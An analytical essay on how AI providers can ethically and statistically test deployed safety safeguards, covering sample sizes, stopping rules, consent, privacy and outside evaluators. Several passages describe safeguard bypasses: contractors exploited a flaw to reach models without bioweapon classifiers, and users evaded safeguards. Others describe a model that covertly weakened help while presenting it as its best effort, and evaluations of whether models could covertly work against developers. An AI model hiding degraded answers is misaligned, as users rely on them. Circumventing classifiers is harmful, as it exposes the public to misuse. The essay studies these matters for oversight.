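People sometimes object to an experiment comparing two options even when they would accept either one for everyone. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes this finding, which Meyer and colleagues called the "A/B illusion". *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, a study of Norwegian government agencies, cites surveys in which many people even preferred giving everyone the option they considered worse over randomising between the two.

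Researchers dispute how widely this aversion applies. Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies, ran six variations, and concluded that the aversion was neither generalisable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the direct repetition reproduced the original result, and that the variations changed several things, such as the number of questions and how many hospitals each participant rated. The aversion seems real in the original scenarios, but it may not apply to chatbot users.

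If it does, companies have a reason to avoid testing. The Norwegian agencies found it easier to launch programmes with uncertain effects on a large scale than to phase them in for study, partly because policymakers wanted to show they could act. An AI company under pressure after a scandal has a similar incentive.

The A/B illusion applies only when both options in an experiment are unobjectionable. If a safeguard experiment leaves one group with no protection against a serious harm, people may object to that option itself, and they may be right.

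### Spam, self-harm and weapons

The severity of a harm affects both what a provider may test and what it can learn. By the formula used earlier for A/B tests, reliably detecting a halving of some harm requires about 47 expected cases in the less protected group. A rarer harm requires more accounts to produce 47 cases, but the number of cases needed stays the same. If the safeguard works, giving it to that group would have prevented about half of those cases.

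Forty-seven extra spam messages are a nuisance, and a large provider might collect them in an hour. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a stricter filter is worth its false alarms. A short test against the existing filter seems acceptable, as long as the company stops it if either version lets through something worse, such as a large phishing campaign.

Conversations about self-harm are common enough to study. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculates from OpenAI's estimates that about 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in October 2025. A provider could compare two replies that clinicians consider equally sound, such as one that gives a hotline number immediately and one that first asks whether the person is safe, but it could not defensibly withhold crisis help from a random group. A test that measured suicide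 attempts would need 47 attempts in one group to detect a halving, and most attempts would never appear in the logs.

Weapons of mass destruction are the extreme case. There is no equipoise about whether to answer a request for a working nerve-agent recipe, and no one could permit a test that needed 47 attacks. Even the requests are rare. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025. Very few of them, if any, would have attempted an attack. If a provider saw no attacks in either group in a year, a standard calculation would still allow a true rate of up to about three a year in each. That result would be useless for judging a safeguard when even one attack matters enormously.

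Evidence about these safeguards has to come mainly from hired testers and models such as the safety case described earlier, though accidental lapses can add a little. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to access Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which ran for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological content. Studying what people did during such a lapse does not require withholding protection from anyone else. But contractors are a poor proxy for the public, and a worse one for terrorists.

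### Tests that keep people protected

Comparing two versions of a safeguard is often the best choice. It estimates which version works better, which is usually what a provider has to decide, but not how much either version achieves compared with having no safeguard.

A provider can also randomise only borderline cases. Suppose it always blocks requests that score above 0.85 on its misuse classifier and always allows those below 0.75. Between those scores, where experts disagree about what to do, it blocks a random half. This design needs about a quarter as many requests as a regression discontinuity to detect the same difference, and it estimates the effect across the whole band instead of at a single score. Wrong decisions within the band must do little damage, so the design would suit requests about ordinary malware better than requests about pathogens.

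Testing a stricter setting leaves no one with less protection against misuse than before. If a safeguard blocks requests that score above 0.80, the provider can lower the cut-off to 0.70 for a random tenth of accounts and see what the additional blocks prevent. The result would be weak evidence of what would happen if the provider raised the cut-off to 0.90, because requests that score between 0.80 and 0.90 differ from those between 0.70 and 0.80. A stricter setting can also cut off someone in distress, and a test should count that as a harm rather than a minor inconvenience.

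Randomising the order of a rollout is easiest to defend when the provider cannot deploy the safeguard everywhere at once. If it can train reviewers for only two countries a month, a lottery is at least as fair as any other way of choosing the order. Delaying a finished safeguard purely to create a control group needs the same justification as withholding it.

A test should have a stopping rule that someone outside the product team can enforce. Suppose two equal groups get different crisis replies, and the provider plans to stop if at least 10 of the first 12 serious failures come from the new version. If the versions are equally good, the provider will wrongly stop the test about 2% of the time. But if the new version triples the failure rate, the provider will stop the test only 39% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 9 of 12 raises the chance of wrongly stopping to 7% and the chance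 of stopping a dangerous version to 65%. The lower threshold is clearly better for self-harm, since abandoning a harmless version is much less serious than continuing with a dangerous one.

The provider can also raise the odds that users get the version that seems to be doing better, which medical researchers call outcome-adaptive randomisation. Fewer people then get the worse version, but only if outcomes arrive quickly. If a jailbreak spreads while the odds are changing, the favoured version will serve more of the users who join in those weeks, so the analyst must compare users who joined in the same week.

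### Consent and the hidden Fable 5 safeguard

Companies rarely ask users to consent to ordinary A/B tests. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches* notes that social media users are rarely even aware of them, and recommends either informed consent or, where advance notice would spoil the study, an explanation afterwards. In medicine, *Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research in severe complicated intra-abdominal sepsis* calls it ironic that doctors need no research consent to treat patients with unvalidated therapies. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* adds that evaluating a minor change in care may not count as research just because it is randomised.

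Researchers studying a safeguard may want to keep it secret because people who know about it try to get round it. Anthropic tried a secret safeguard when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Although this was not an experiment, the reaction shows what users may tolerate.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, and gave weaker help without telling users. It did notify users when its cybersecurity and biology safeguards switched to another model. Anthropic had disclosed the policy of weakening help in a 319-page document about the model and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

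AI researchers found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the restriction would hinder people building AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research.

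Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible, with flagged requests falling back openly to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing. Anthropic said a hidden one could be narrower, which allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy, but the restriction remained, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it entirely.

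Anthropic's reason is partly persuasive, since misusers can't work around a safeguard they don't notice. But legitimate users who don't notice it can't recognise a false alarm, report it or go elsewhere. This made the claim of very few false positives harder to check, because the people best placed to spot mistakes did not know to look for them. Outside researchers could also have mistaken deliberately weakened answers for the model's real ability.

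A provider can announce that it tests different safeguards, explain the possible consequences, and publish the design afterwards. It does not have to reveal its cut-off or tell users which group they are in. This level of disclosure seems enough for most tests, as long as users can tell when the model has refused. It does not seem enough when a deliberately weakened answer is presented as the model's best effort, because the user may rely on it.

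### Privacy, and what the law allows

Even a study that changes nothing for users needs their records. People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and debts, so a random sample of conversations is far more sensitive than a sample of clicks.

In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that METR's sample covered periods before and after a model release so that METR could compare usage. Outside researchers could use the same arrangement for a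 before-and-after study of a safeguard.

The privacy protections would remove much of what such a study needs, though:

- The system drops categories with too few users or conversations. At 20 cases per 100,000, a sample of 250,000 contains about 50 cases of misuse, and splitting them by topic could make them disappear. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially.
- Nobody could check Claude's answers against the private conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.
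- Each study used a new random sample and could not follow accounts over time, so it could not show whether a blocked user came back.
- Anthropic shared most categories describing misuse but withheld descriptions of how users evaded its safeguards. Altered or removed categories covered about 3–4% of conversations in each study.

Restricting publication of a list of evasion methods is sensible, because the list would help people who want to misuse the system. A trusted evaluator could still examine it inside the company.

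Anthropic's privacy standard uses three tests from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. The data should not single out a person, link to other records about them, or support a specific conclusion about them. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, although it linked one category to a popular open-source project. That is encouraging for aggregated results, but the team did not test what would happen if researchers received account histories.

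An outsider can calculate the basic effect of a randomised A/B test from four numbers: the counts of accounts and cases in each group. Quasi-experiments usually need longer histories to check trends or adjust for who got the safeguard, so they may require more access to users' data even though they interfere less with users.

The law requires consent less often than many users might expect. The US federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies conduct or support, so they usually don't apply to a test that a company funds itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, lists consent as one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company may be able to rely on another ground, such as its legitimate interests, but health data, which many conversations about self-harm contain, requires an additional justification.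 The regulation does not cover anonymous information, so whether it applies to a study depends partly on whether the data meets the tests for anonymity.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act, as adopted in 2022, allows vetted researchers to request data from very large online platforms and search engines, including to assess whether their measures against systemic risks work. This provision applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, so it does not automatically cover every popular chatbot. X is a designated platform, so researchers could in principle use the provision to request records of Grok's image restrictions.

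Laws can also limit what a provider may randomise. California's Adam's Law, which takes effect in July 2027, requires crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). After that date, a provider presumably could not withhold parental alerts from a random group of Californian teenagers, but it could still compare two kinds of alert that both comply.

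### Who can run these studies

For now, mostly AI providers can run quasi-experimental studies of deployed safeguards, because they hold the records and control the safeguards. They also decide which results to publish and benefit when those results look good.

Outsiders can test a product from their own accounts, but a dispute over such a test may be impossible to settle without the company's logs. Common Sense Media found that up to an hour of conversation with ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders rarely triggered an alert to a linked parent account. OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have finished before parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). OpenAI could resolve much of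 the dispute by publishing when each test account's controls became active and when its system flagged each conversation.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Customer data remains off limits. METR could therefore examine how Anthropic evaluates a safeguard, but apparently could not read a sample of live conversations to check the misuse rate itself.

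An earlier METR project shows how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned the speed of AI research, not safeguards. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

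*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, sets out the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will examine the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on training and internal use, so none seems designed to measure whether a safeguard reduced misuse by the public.

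Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the access falls short of the "employee-like access" promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to internal messages matters for safeguard studies because they may be the only record of why a team chose a launch date or abandoned a test.

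Funding is another problem. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

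### What a credible report discloses

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Regular publication would help, especially if the definitions stay the same. OpenAI's October 2026 figures on teenagers show what could go wrong.

OpenAI said that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, this does not show that the reminders work, because many people would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could test this with little harm by delaying the reminder by ten minutes for a random half of teenagers, then comparing how many in each group stopped within five minutes of when the reminder was originally due.

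A second figure lacks a denominator. Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* (2026) reports that teenagers with access to ChatGPT for Teens sent 2.7 million more learning-related messages on average than those still waiting for it. Even if the product had no effect, this gap would appear if every teenager sent three such messages and the group with access had 900,000 more members. Messages per teenager, before and after access, would be much more informative.

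Unpublished null results are harder for readers to notice. Suppose a provider tests 20 safeguards, of which 4 work, and each test has only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. On average, it will find 0.8 real successes. At the usual two-sided 5% threshold, the 16 useless safeguards will produce another 0.4 apparent successes by chance. If the provider publishes only successes, about a third of them will be false, even though each report could look flawless on its own.

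| What to disclose | What it lets readers check |
|---|---|
| Main outcome and analysis, fixed before anyone sees the results | Whether the provider picked the most flattering outcome |
| Dates of every change to the model, classifier, cut-off, price and enforcement rules | Whether something else explains the effect |
| Accounts and cases in each group, with exclusions | The absolute effect, and who is missing from it |
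| How the provider labelled misuse, with error rates for each group and period | Whether the safeguard changed the measurement |
| Confidence intervals, false alarms and other harms | How large the effect could be, and what it cost |
| Null results, stopped tests and cancelled rollouts | Whether the published results are typical |
| What the company redacted, and why | Which conclusions outsiders cannot verify |

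Some of these details could help people misuse the system. A provider can give an exact cut-off or a successful jailbreak to an outside evaluator in confidence and publish the rest. It could also give the evaluator each test plan before the test begins. An evaluator with access to the internal list of experiments could then compare how many the provider ran with how many it reported, without reading customer conversations.
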